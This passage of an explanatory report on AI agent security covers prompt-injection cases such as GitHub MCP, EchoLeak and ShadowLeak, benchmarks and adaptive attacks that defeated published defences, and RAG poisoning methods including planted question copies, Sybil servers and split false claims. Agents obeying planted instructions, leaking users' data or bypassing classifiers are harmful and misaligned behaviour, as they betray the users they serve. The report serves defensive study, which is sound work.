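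GitHub's server carried out authorised requests from an authorised account, so it had no flaw to patch. Invariant Labs therefore recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring its traffic, and it sells products for both. A user could get much of the same protection more simply by giving the server a credential that gives access only to that repository. The researchers also say the attack works on any agent that uses the server, whatever the model, but their experiments focused on one application.

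Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers who check every action can avoid the attack, but the researchers suspect many choose "always allow".

### The flaws in Anthropic's Git server

The second case did involve faulty code. `mcp-server-git` is a reference server that Anthropic maintains so that agents can use Git, the version-control program. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three flaws in it:

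- CVE-2025-68143: the tool for creating a repository accepted any directory on the computer.
- CVE-2025-68144: another tool passed its arguments to Git without checking them, which allowed a caller to overwrite files.
- CVE-2025-68145: an operator could start the server with a setting that confined it to one repository, but the server never compared later calls with that setting.

These are ordinary failures to check input. Prompt injection makes them exploitable, because someone who can influence what the agent reads can also influence the arguments it sends. An attacker could read files into the model's context, destroy files and, if the agent also had a tool for writing files, run code on the user's machine. After reading a file into the context, the attacker would still need a way to get it out.

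Cyata, which sells controls for AI agents, first reported the problem on 24 June 2025. The report was marked only "informative" the next day. Anthropic accepted the findings in September, after a second report demonstrated code execution, and released a fix on 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) and Cyata give 2025.12.18 as the repaired version, while OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a vulnerability-database record, lists only versions before 2025.12.17 as affected by the missing path check. On either account, users of 2025.12.18 or later are safe from these flaws. The update can't stop an injected instruction from misusing the server inside the repository the operator has allowed.

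### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. They named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider only had to send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Copilot put confidential details in a web address in its answer, and the employee's application contacted that address without the employee clicking on anything.

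Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the application could contact. The attack could potentially expose anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

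Nobody is known to have stolen data with EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in real use. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that a dozen products had already shown similar leaks. EchoLeak was new because it didn't require the victim to click anything.

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it had access to a Gmail account. The attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have noticed. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

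### How AgentDojo measures susceptibility

A demonstration proves that an attack can work but not how often it does. AgentDojo was an early attempt to measure this with agents that make several tool calls in a row. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

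| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a test case, the agent might have to count the day's appointments while a calendar entry or email contains an instruction to send the attacker a security code. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the code was sent. The designers avoided using a second language model as a judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark had over 900 combinations by June 2026.

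AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

The last two need not add up to 100%. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 20 of 100 cases and the user gets a correct, clean result in 55. In the other 25, the agent resisted the attack but failed at its job, perhaps because it stopped work or became confused. An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two measures.

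In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text used the correct names of the user and the model. A wrong name for either cut the rate to about 23%. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, the rate was 92%. The rate was zero for one travel goal that combined two unrelated actions, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data. Instructions near the end of a tool result worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

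### Results for models released in 2026

Current models do far better, although most of the detailed evidence comes from one developer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on the model's tests, gives results from July 2026 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. British and American government institutes and other model developers helped build the benchmark, which contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models in an earlier public competition. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

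| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude. The figures still come from a developer comparing its own models with its rivals', but Shaikh and Montaruli's independent tests of poisoned tool descriptions also found that recent Claude models did much better than GPT-5.5.

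The same system card includes harder tests, in which attackers refined their texts over many attempts. All results below are for models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
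|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

A model's vulnerability to hidden instructions depends heavily on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7% of coding attempts, but the model was much more vulnerable in a browser. VentureBeat observed that the Opus 4.8 system card separated the results by setting and that other developers' cards did not. For most models on the market, a firm therefore can't look up the figure that matches its own use.

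Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against the new ones in the coding test. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself would probably have had a success rate above 0.56%.

### What a 1% success rate means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. A short calculation supports that. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100:

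1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

So an attacker who fails 99 times out of 100 still has about a 63% chance of getting through once in 100 attempts.

Treating attempts as independent is an idealisation, mainly because some tasks are easier to hijack than others. Suppose half of all tasks can never be hijacked and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task now have only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the rest, that chance is about 10%. Whenever vulnerability varies between tasks, the simple formula overstates the chance of hijacking a randomly chosen one.

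In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. An older result also differs from what independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that 2025 model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. With independent attempts, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

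Other departures from independence are harder to quantify. An attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts than on the first, but a defender who notices those failures may block further attempts.

For attackers who don't care which victim they get, it hardly matters whether agents fail independently of one another. If 100 agents at different firms read a planted page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker gets one victim on average, even if the failures are correlated. If a million agents read it, the average is 10,000. Someone who plants a page about a common medical device is more like this kind of attacker than like one who repeatedly tries to break into a single firm.

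### Delimiters, training and classifiers

A host can try to prevent the model from obeying instructions in retrieved text. The simplest method is to put markers, called delimiters, around each tool result and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Microsoft's version is called spotlighting. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads. Both methods add text to the context and rely on the model to give that text more weight than the attacker's.

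Model developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The training examples contain instructions planted in retrieved data, and the model learns to answer the user's request without following them. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two published methods of this type. Because the model learns the ranking from examples, it may fail to apply it to text unlike those examples.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read each tool result and flag any that seem to contain an injection. A firm can add one without changing its main model. But whether an instruction is hostile often depends on context. A request to send a file to the compliance team could be routine or an attempt to steal the file, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the email alone. If it flags all such requests, it also blocks legitimate ones. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, a classifier cut the attack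 success rate to about 8%, but its false alarms greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Limiting which tools the agent could call cut the rate slightly further, to 7.5%, without depending on recognising hostile text. Injection classifiers also don't protect against pages that contain false claims but no instructions.

### What adaptive testing found

Developers of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are misleading because a real attacker will study the defence and change the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated attacks that improved through feedback and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most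 of the defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
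| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two methods and 2% against Meta SecAlign. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, the retrieved text must have caused them. But an attacker can defeat this check by finding text that takes effect only in the first run, and the automated search found such text by chance even though it was given no information about MELON.

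On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A defence that withstands automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and against classifiers their search could use the confidence score from each attempt. Someone planting a page for unknown readers would have no score and, in most cases, no way to see why an attempt failed. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks. The study does show that when few attacks from a fixed set succeed against a defence, this is very little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers "useful—but limited",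 because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### The case for layered defences

The laboratories accept much of this criticism. In its system card, Anthropic cites the study by Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, but argues that several imperfect defences together still make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Many of its products run "probes" that check tool results before the model acts on them. Some also offer an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. An attacker then has to write text that the probes miss, that the model follows, and that leads to a call the classifier lets through. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

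The measured benefit varies widely between models and tests. In the coding tests, probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 by about two thirds. For Mythos 5 they hardly changed it (0.45% to 0.41%), and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11, perhaps by chance. Combining probes with outgoing checks, both of which operate outside the model, worked much better in the browser tests, where it reduced the rate for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero.

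The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more than these results support. Even if every future attack resembled those in the test, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 2% of scenarios. Some future attacks will differ, because attackers will eventually adapt to auto mode itself. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

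Anthropic's argument that layers fail independently also deserves some caution. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still got past combinations of several classifiers, presumably because the classifiers often miss the same attacks. A check on outgoing calls is a better second layer than another text filter because it examines something different. The planted page about the pump may read like ordinary safety guidance, but the message it leads the agent to send still has to carry the complaint files to an address the analyst never gave.

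## False content and the weighing of sources

A check on outgoing calls can stop the analyst's assistant from sending complaint files to a stranger, but it would allow an email to the right colleague that has no attachment and wrongly reports that the Orrin P3 is safe. Content poisoning, such as a convincing false article in the search results, could lead the assistant to send that email. Injection classifiers miss the article because it contains no instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help either, because the assistant is supposed to use the facts it retrieves.

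False content can also do direct damage. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page in its search results. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI security agents, which use published write-ups of software flaws to decide what to do next.

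### What a false text needs in order to succeed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler arrangement than an agent. A program called a retriever finds the passages in a database that best match a question, and a language model answers from them. The attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, then adds a few texts to the database without being able to read the rest of it or query the model. Each planted text P has to meet two conditions:

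- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). D is the original database, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E is the set of passages that the retriever returns for Q.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q, P) = R. The model gives the false answer when P is the only passage it reads.

The retrievers in the study convert the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A copy of the question is the closest possible match, but it contains nothing to support a false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. S is a copy of the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune S further, though this made little difference to the results. I is a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. A language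 model wrote this passage and tried again if the passage alone didn't produce the false answer, needing around two attempts on average.

The main test used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with a database of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and the retriever returned five passages. Leaving out either part of the text shows why the attack needs both:

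| Planted text | Planted share of the five passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The model saw hardly any genuine passages because the number of planted texts equalled the number of passages returned. The 97% reflects how easily five texts can crowd out 2.7 million, but it is little evidence of how a model weighs a false claim against a true one. A variation with another question set, HotpotQA, is more informative. When the retriever returned 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. Against an early kind of agent that could search in several steps, it succeeded 52% to 72% of the time, depending on the question set.

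The first defences did little. Rewording the question before the search cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Deleting identical texts changed nothing, since each planted text had its own wording. Zou and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text looks to a language model, but passages written by GPT-4 looked about as normal as real ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports good results from retrieving more passages, then combining perplexity with a check for similar texts.

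The later *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) plants only one text per question and still reports better results than earlier methods. However, success depends heavily on the database. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the original attack succeeded 61% of the time on Natural Questions and 3% on a modified version of it. The retriever also returned far fewer of the planted texts on the modified version, so the attack probably failed mostly because it did not meet the retrieval condition.

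A retriever that combines vector search with keyword search can make that condition harder to meet. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), such a hybrid blocked every attack that used texts mathematically tuned against the vector search. Copying the question's words is cruder but harder to stop, because it raises a text's rank in both kinds of search. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), one vector retriever returned the planted text every time when the attack used copying alone. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question. Against a hybrid retriever, copying two random words from a long scientific query was enough 39.5% of the time. A filter that rejected texts overlapping too much with the query stopped full copies, but it also made ordinary search results worse.

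### Agents that can search again

An agent can compare sources and look further when they disagree, so it should be harder to fool than a system that reads five passages once. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this on four fictional webs with 15,476 articles. They put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results and left all the true articles in place. The agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

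| Model | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, one false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People using the same search tool scored 98% and 93%, although the sample was small and came from only one of the webs. The agents hardly reacted to the contradiction. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question in the normal condition and 6.61 with the false article, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top rank as a sign of reliability, but they did not test lower positions.

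Dong and colleagues' results suggest that an unreliable page can influence a model without being the top search result. They added one such page after the five real results of a Google search and ran 300 test cases on 17 models. The attack success rate ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could choose its own searches, to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, which received the results of a single search. Averaged over all models in the single-search setting, pages with misinformation succeeded 72.9% of the time and pages with hidden instructions 55.3%. When GPT-5 could choose its searches, it never obeyed a hidden instruction but remained vulnerable to other kinds of unreliable page. Resistance to injected instructions evidently doesn't carry over to false claims, so the large improvements in injection tests during 2026 are little evidence that models have become better at resisting false claims.

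Both studies probably overstate how often an ordinary false page would succeed. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Shah and Ozgur gave their agents a basic prompt with no special safeguards. Neither study included a model released in 2026, and both used invented facts or events after the models' training, so the models couldn't check the claims against what they already knew. This lack of prior knowledge is realistic for the analyst, who is searching because the model can't know about a recent recall.

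More searching helps when the software enforces it. GPT-4.1-mini, left to decide when to stop, accepted the bad page in about 74% of cases whether its limit was three searches or nine. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to filter the results as a separate task worked better, catching 44% of the bad pages and cutting the attack success rate roughly in half. The model could therefore recognise some unreliable pages when that was its only task, even though it used similar pages when answering a question.

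### How merging can favour an attacker

With several servers, the host or a gateway may have to merge their results into one ranked list before the model sees them. Relevance scores from different servers are rarely comparable, because each server calculates them in its own way. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each document's position in each server's list:

score(d) = Σ 1/(k + rank)

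The sum runs over every server that returns document d. The constant k is usually 60, which keeps first place from counting for much more than second or third. Suppose an attacker runs two of the servers connected to the host:

| Document | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False article | First on two servers run by the attacker | 2/61 = 0.0328 |
| Sound article | Third on two honest servers | 2/63 = 0.0317 |
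| Licensed journal article | First on the publisher's server only | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The false article ranks first because appearing on a second server doubles a document's score, whereas moving from third place to first raises it by only 3%. With a single server, the attacker's article would score 0.0164 and rank below any document that two honest servers both placed in their top 61. Rewarding agreement makes sense when the servers are independent, but it fails badly when one party controls several of them.

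The journal article is at a disadvantage even without an attack. Only the publisher's server can return it, so it scores at most 0.0164, however relevant it is. Federated retrieval brings together collections that don't overlap, but this way of merging penalises material that only one of them holds.

Running a second server is cheap, and the official registry's check on domain control doesn't stop one person with two domains from listing two apparently unrelated servers. Security engineers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as several. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of the same tactic in systems whose participants jointly improve retrieval without sharing their raw data. The attacker still has to get the host to connect to both servers, and an administrator's list of approved servers makes that much harder.

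But the attacker may not need a server. If two honest search companies both rank a planted page first, the page also scores 2/61. A page that repeats the words of likely questions could rank first on several search engines at once, and a vetted list of servers doesn't protect against this.

The host can give each server a weight *w* and add up *w*/(60 + rank) for each article. If unfamiliar servers get half weight, the attacker's two servers contribute 0.0164 and the sound article ranks above the false one. Four such servers bring the false article back to 0.0328. Because an operator can offset a lower weight by adding servers, the host also needs to group servers by operator and count only the best position from each group. This requires knowing who owns each server, and proof of control over one domain doesn't show that the same person owns another.

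Even honest servers may not be independent of each other. Two search companies may buy results from the same index, and 20 news sites may reprint one press release from a pump's maker. The release is only one source on whether the pump is safe, however many servers return it. A host therefore has to trace claims to their origin as far as it can, and signed proof of authorship would make this easier.

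Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, describe an attack that is even harder to trace. They spread a false claim over five short documents, each with a different role. One document might blur the distinction between the right and wrong answers, while another presents the false claim as background knowledge. By default, only about 19 to 29 words in each 120-word document serve the attack, so a reviewer who checks documents one at a time may see nothing suspicious. They tested 108 configurations, using one or two databases and poisoning one or both. Poisoning both databases, or retrieving more documents, made the model more likely to read several of the poisoned documents together. Clean databases and better retrievers weakened the effect. Adding a clean source therefore helps, but each compromised source gives the attacker another way into the context.

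### Which document a model prefers

When contradictory documents are in the context, the model has to choose between them or report the conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. They first measured how likely a model was to choose each answer when the tables had no named source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

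All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies ranked first overall across all the models. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker can exploit these preferences by claiming to be a government agency, unless the claim is checked against something outside the text.

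Repetition was often stronger than the source. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against the opposite claim from social media, presented in three ways:

| Social media evidence | Average shift from the original preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Every model preferred social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points | Models kept preferring the government |
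| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points | Every model preferred the repeated claim |

The models responded mainly to the number of copies in the context, not the number of people making the claim. Adding a second account's name above the same table had little effect, but a second copy from the same account had a large one. A host could respond by merging identical passages into one entry that lists their sources, though paraphrased copies would be harder to find. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but often failed to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and prompting it to consider credibility removed up to 79% of the effect.

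These models are older and smaller than those in current commercial agents, and they had to answer without reasoning first. A current agent might do better. The experiment also did not test the effect of style, since every claim appeared in a table. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured passages that agreed with their training and passages that language models had written. If the second preference persists, a false article written by a model is both easy to produce and more likely to be accepted by the agent that reads it.

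Prior belief offers some protection to well-known facts, but it can fail. Zou and colleagues' main test used questions such as who wrote a famous theme song, and GPT-4 still gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time when nearly every retrieved passage supported it. Prior belief can also do harm, because a model that learned in training that the Orrin P3 is reliable might give too little weight to a genuine recall.

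### What authority can mean

Preferring government sources is a reasonable starting point, but "authority" can mean several things. It can mean identity, in that the notice really comes from the regulator. It can also mean expertise on the question, which the pump's engineers have plenty of, along with a financial interest in the answer. A journal may have authority because editors and reviewers checked an article before publication, and a source can also earn authority by having been right before. A nurse posting on a forum may have no authority of any kind that a host could check, and still be the first person to describe the fault.

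A source's credibility depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a general ranking might place newspapers above individuals. They conclude that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and add that companies can capture institutions and that institutions may drown out people with direct experience. A regulator's notice is excellent evidence that a recall exists, but the absence of a notice is weaker evidence that a pump is safe, because the regulator may not have investigated it.

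A single trust score for each server can't reflect how much its documents vary in reliability. This is especially true of a web search server, because its operator wrote almost none of what it returns. Dong and colleagues examined 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries and classed 4.3% as coming from content farms or similar sites. If such pages were spread evenly and at random, about one in five sets of five results would contain at least one (1 − 0.957^5 ≈ 0.20). With a high score for the server, the host would trust those pages as much as the good ones, and with a low score it would also discount the regulator's own website. The firm's document store has the same problem if it holds both its engineers' test reports and complaints from the public web form. The host needs to judge each document and its author in relation to the question, and to use the server's reputation mainly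 as evidence that the server passes documents on unaltered.

### Answering from each source separately

Some defences stop retrieved documents from influencing one another. The host gives the model one document at a time, asks the same question each time, and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are published examples. Isolating documents this way addresses the repetition effect, because the model never sees two copies together. It also limits a persuasive text to one vote, however long or cleverly written.

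With a simple vote, it is easy to work out when the correct answer is safe. Let *h* be the number of honest documents that lead the model to the correct answer, *e* the number of honest documents that lead it to a wrong one, and *c* the number of corrupted documents. The correct answer must win if

*h* > *c* + *e*

Suppose four documents support the correct answer, one honest document is mistaken and an attacker controls two more. The correct answer wins by at least four votes to three, whatever the attacker's documents contain. If the attacker adds a third document, the vote could tie at four to four, so the correct answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

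The guarantee holds only if few of the retrieved documents are corrupt. In Zou and colleagues' main attack, nearly all of the five retrieved passages are planted, so a vote among them would usually return the attacker's answer. Retrieving 50 passages helps only if enough of the genuine ones answer the question. If 42 genuine passages don't answer it and three answer it correctly, five planted passages still win the vote.

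An organisation that runs a single database can make the assumption more plausible by controlling who may add documents. In federated retrieval nobody has that control. One party may own several servers, honest servers may all return the same planted page, and the search tends to select texts that someone has written to match the question. The host therefore has to give votes to independent origins, which again raises the problem of identifying them. If it counts servers or web addresses instead, the proof is still valid, but *c* may be far larger than the host supposes.

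Voting can also fail when there is no attacker. Shah and Ozgur designed their questions so that no single article contained the whole answer, and a model that reads one article at a time can't answer such questions. The majority can also be wrong. On the morning of a recall, the regulator's notice may be the only document that mentions it, while a dozen older reviews say the pump has had no recalls, which was true when they were published. A vote would discard the notice. For a safety question, the assistant should instead tell the analyst that the notice contradicts the reviews, and give the date of each.

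## Labels and signatures that show where content came from

Before the analyst's assistant can report that a regulator's notice contradicts a dozen older reviews, it needs evidence of who wrote the notice and when. That evidence may be a label, which is a statement a server attaches to its own tools or results, or a digital signature, which the host can check without relying on the server.

### MCP's labels for tools and content

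MCP calls its labels annotations. Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool, each either true or false:

| Hint | Default | Meaning when true | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool changes nothing | Skip the approval dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
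| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool deals with outside parties | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations can destroy data and contact unknown outside parties. Every non-default value describes a tool as safer, so a server can use the hints only to make such a host less careful.

Even a hint set in good faith can be misleading. The firm's administrator could reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false for the document store, which holds only the firm's own files. But hospitals' fault reports reach the store through a public web form, so a search can return text from anyone on the internet.

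Servers can also annotate individual pieces of content. The `audience` field shows whether an item is for the user, the model or both. The `priority` field runs from 0 (entirely optional) to 1 (effectively required), and `lastModified` gives the time of the last change. An item from the medical publisher might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "Flow-rate errors in the Orrin P3 at low battery charge. Excerpt: ...",
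  "annotations": {
    "audience": ["assistant"],
    "priority": 0.8,
    "lastModified": "2025-11-04T09:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

*Annotations*, an early Model Context Protocol documentation page, describes this metadata as separate from what the model sees, so it helps only if the host uses it. A host could drop low-priority items when the context is nearly full, or pass the dates on to the model when two notices conflict. But nothing in the protocol checks the date, so a server can put today's date on a planted page. The protocol's separate time-to-live fields set only how long a client may reuse a copy. None of the three annotation fields identifies an author or an earlier source, so they record very little provenance.

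### Hints and contracts

When developers first discussed the tool hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much to rely on them. Model Context Protocol recounted this history in a March 2026 post, when five proposals for new annotations were open.

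The maintainers argue in the post that hints are useful where trust already exists. For example, a firm that runs its own document store can rely on the search tool's read-only hint to let the assistant search without approval, while still requiring approval for deletions. A policy engine can also use hints to apply rules, such as blocking open-world tools once a session has read private data. So far hosts do little of this. Most treat the installation of a server as the only sign of trust, and none shows annotations in its approval dialogs. The nearest equivalent in wide use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

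Hints can't make a model resist injected instructions, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. A hint on one tool also can't show whether the tools in a session combine to form Willison's lethal trifecta.

The maintainers therefore distinguish hints, which inform decisions and are still useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are guarantees that some mechanism enforces. If a proposed label would help only when it is true, they want access control, the network or the program's runtime to enforce the guarantee instead. For example, a firm that needs to be certain that the unit converter never sends data out should block its network access, regardless of its annotations.

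Hosmer's stricter rule seems right for servers run by strangers. The four hints can only make a tool look safer, so a host that ignores hints from these servers loses some convenience but no security.

### Draft labels for the data itself

The hints describe a tool, but the risk often depends on the particular call. A tool that can both read and delete files has to be marked as destructive, so the host interrupts the user even for a harmless read. In *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP, Sam Morrow of GitHub proposes a remedy called tool resolution. Before a call, the client would send the server the intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with hints for that call.

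The server still writes those hints, so tool resolution makes them more precise but not more trustworthy. It also adds a risk, because the server returns the complete definition, which gives a malicious server another chance to replace the description that the user approved. A careful host would take only the hints from the reply, or compare everything else with the version it has pinned. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who reviewed the proposal, raised the related problem that the returned input schema might differ from the one the client used to prepare the call.

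Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have also drafted SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, after GitHub and OpenAI ran into gaps while operating MCP in production. It extends labels from tools to the data that tools return. A summary that SamMorrowDrums posted lists five fields for results:

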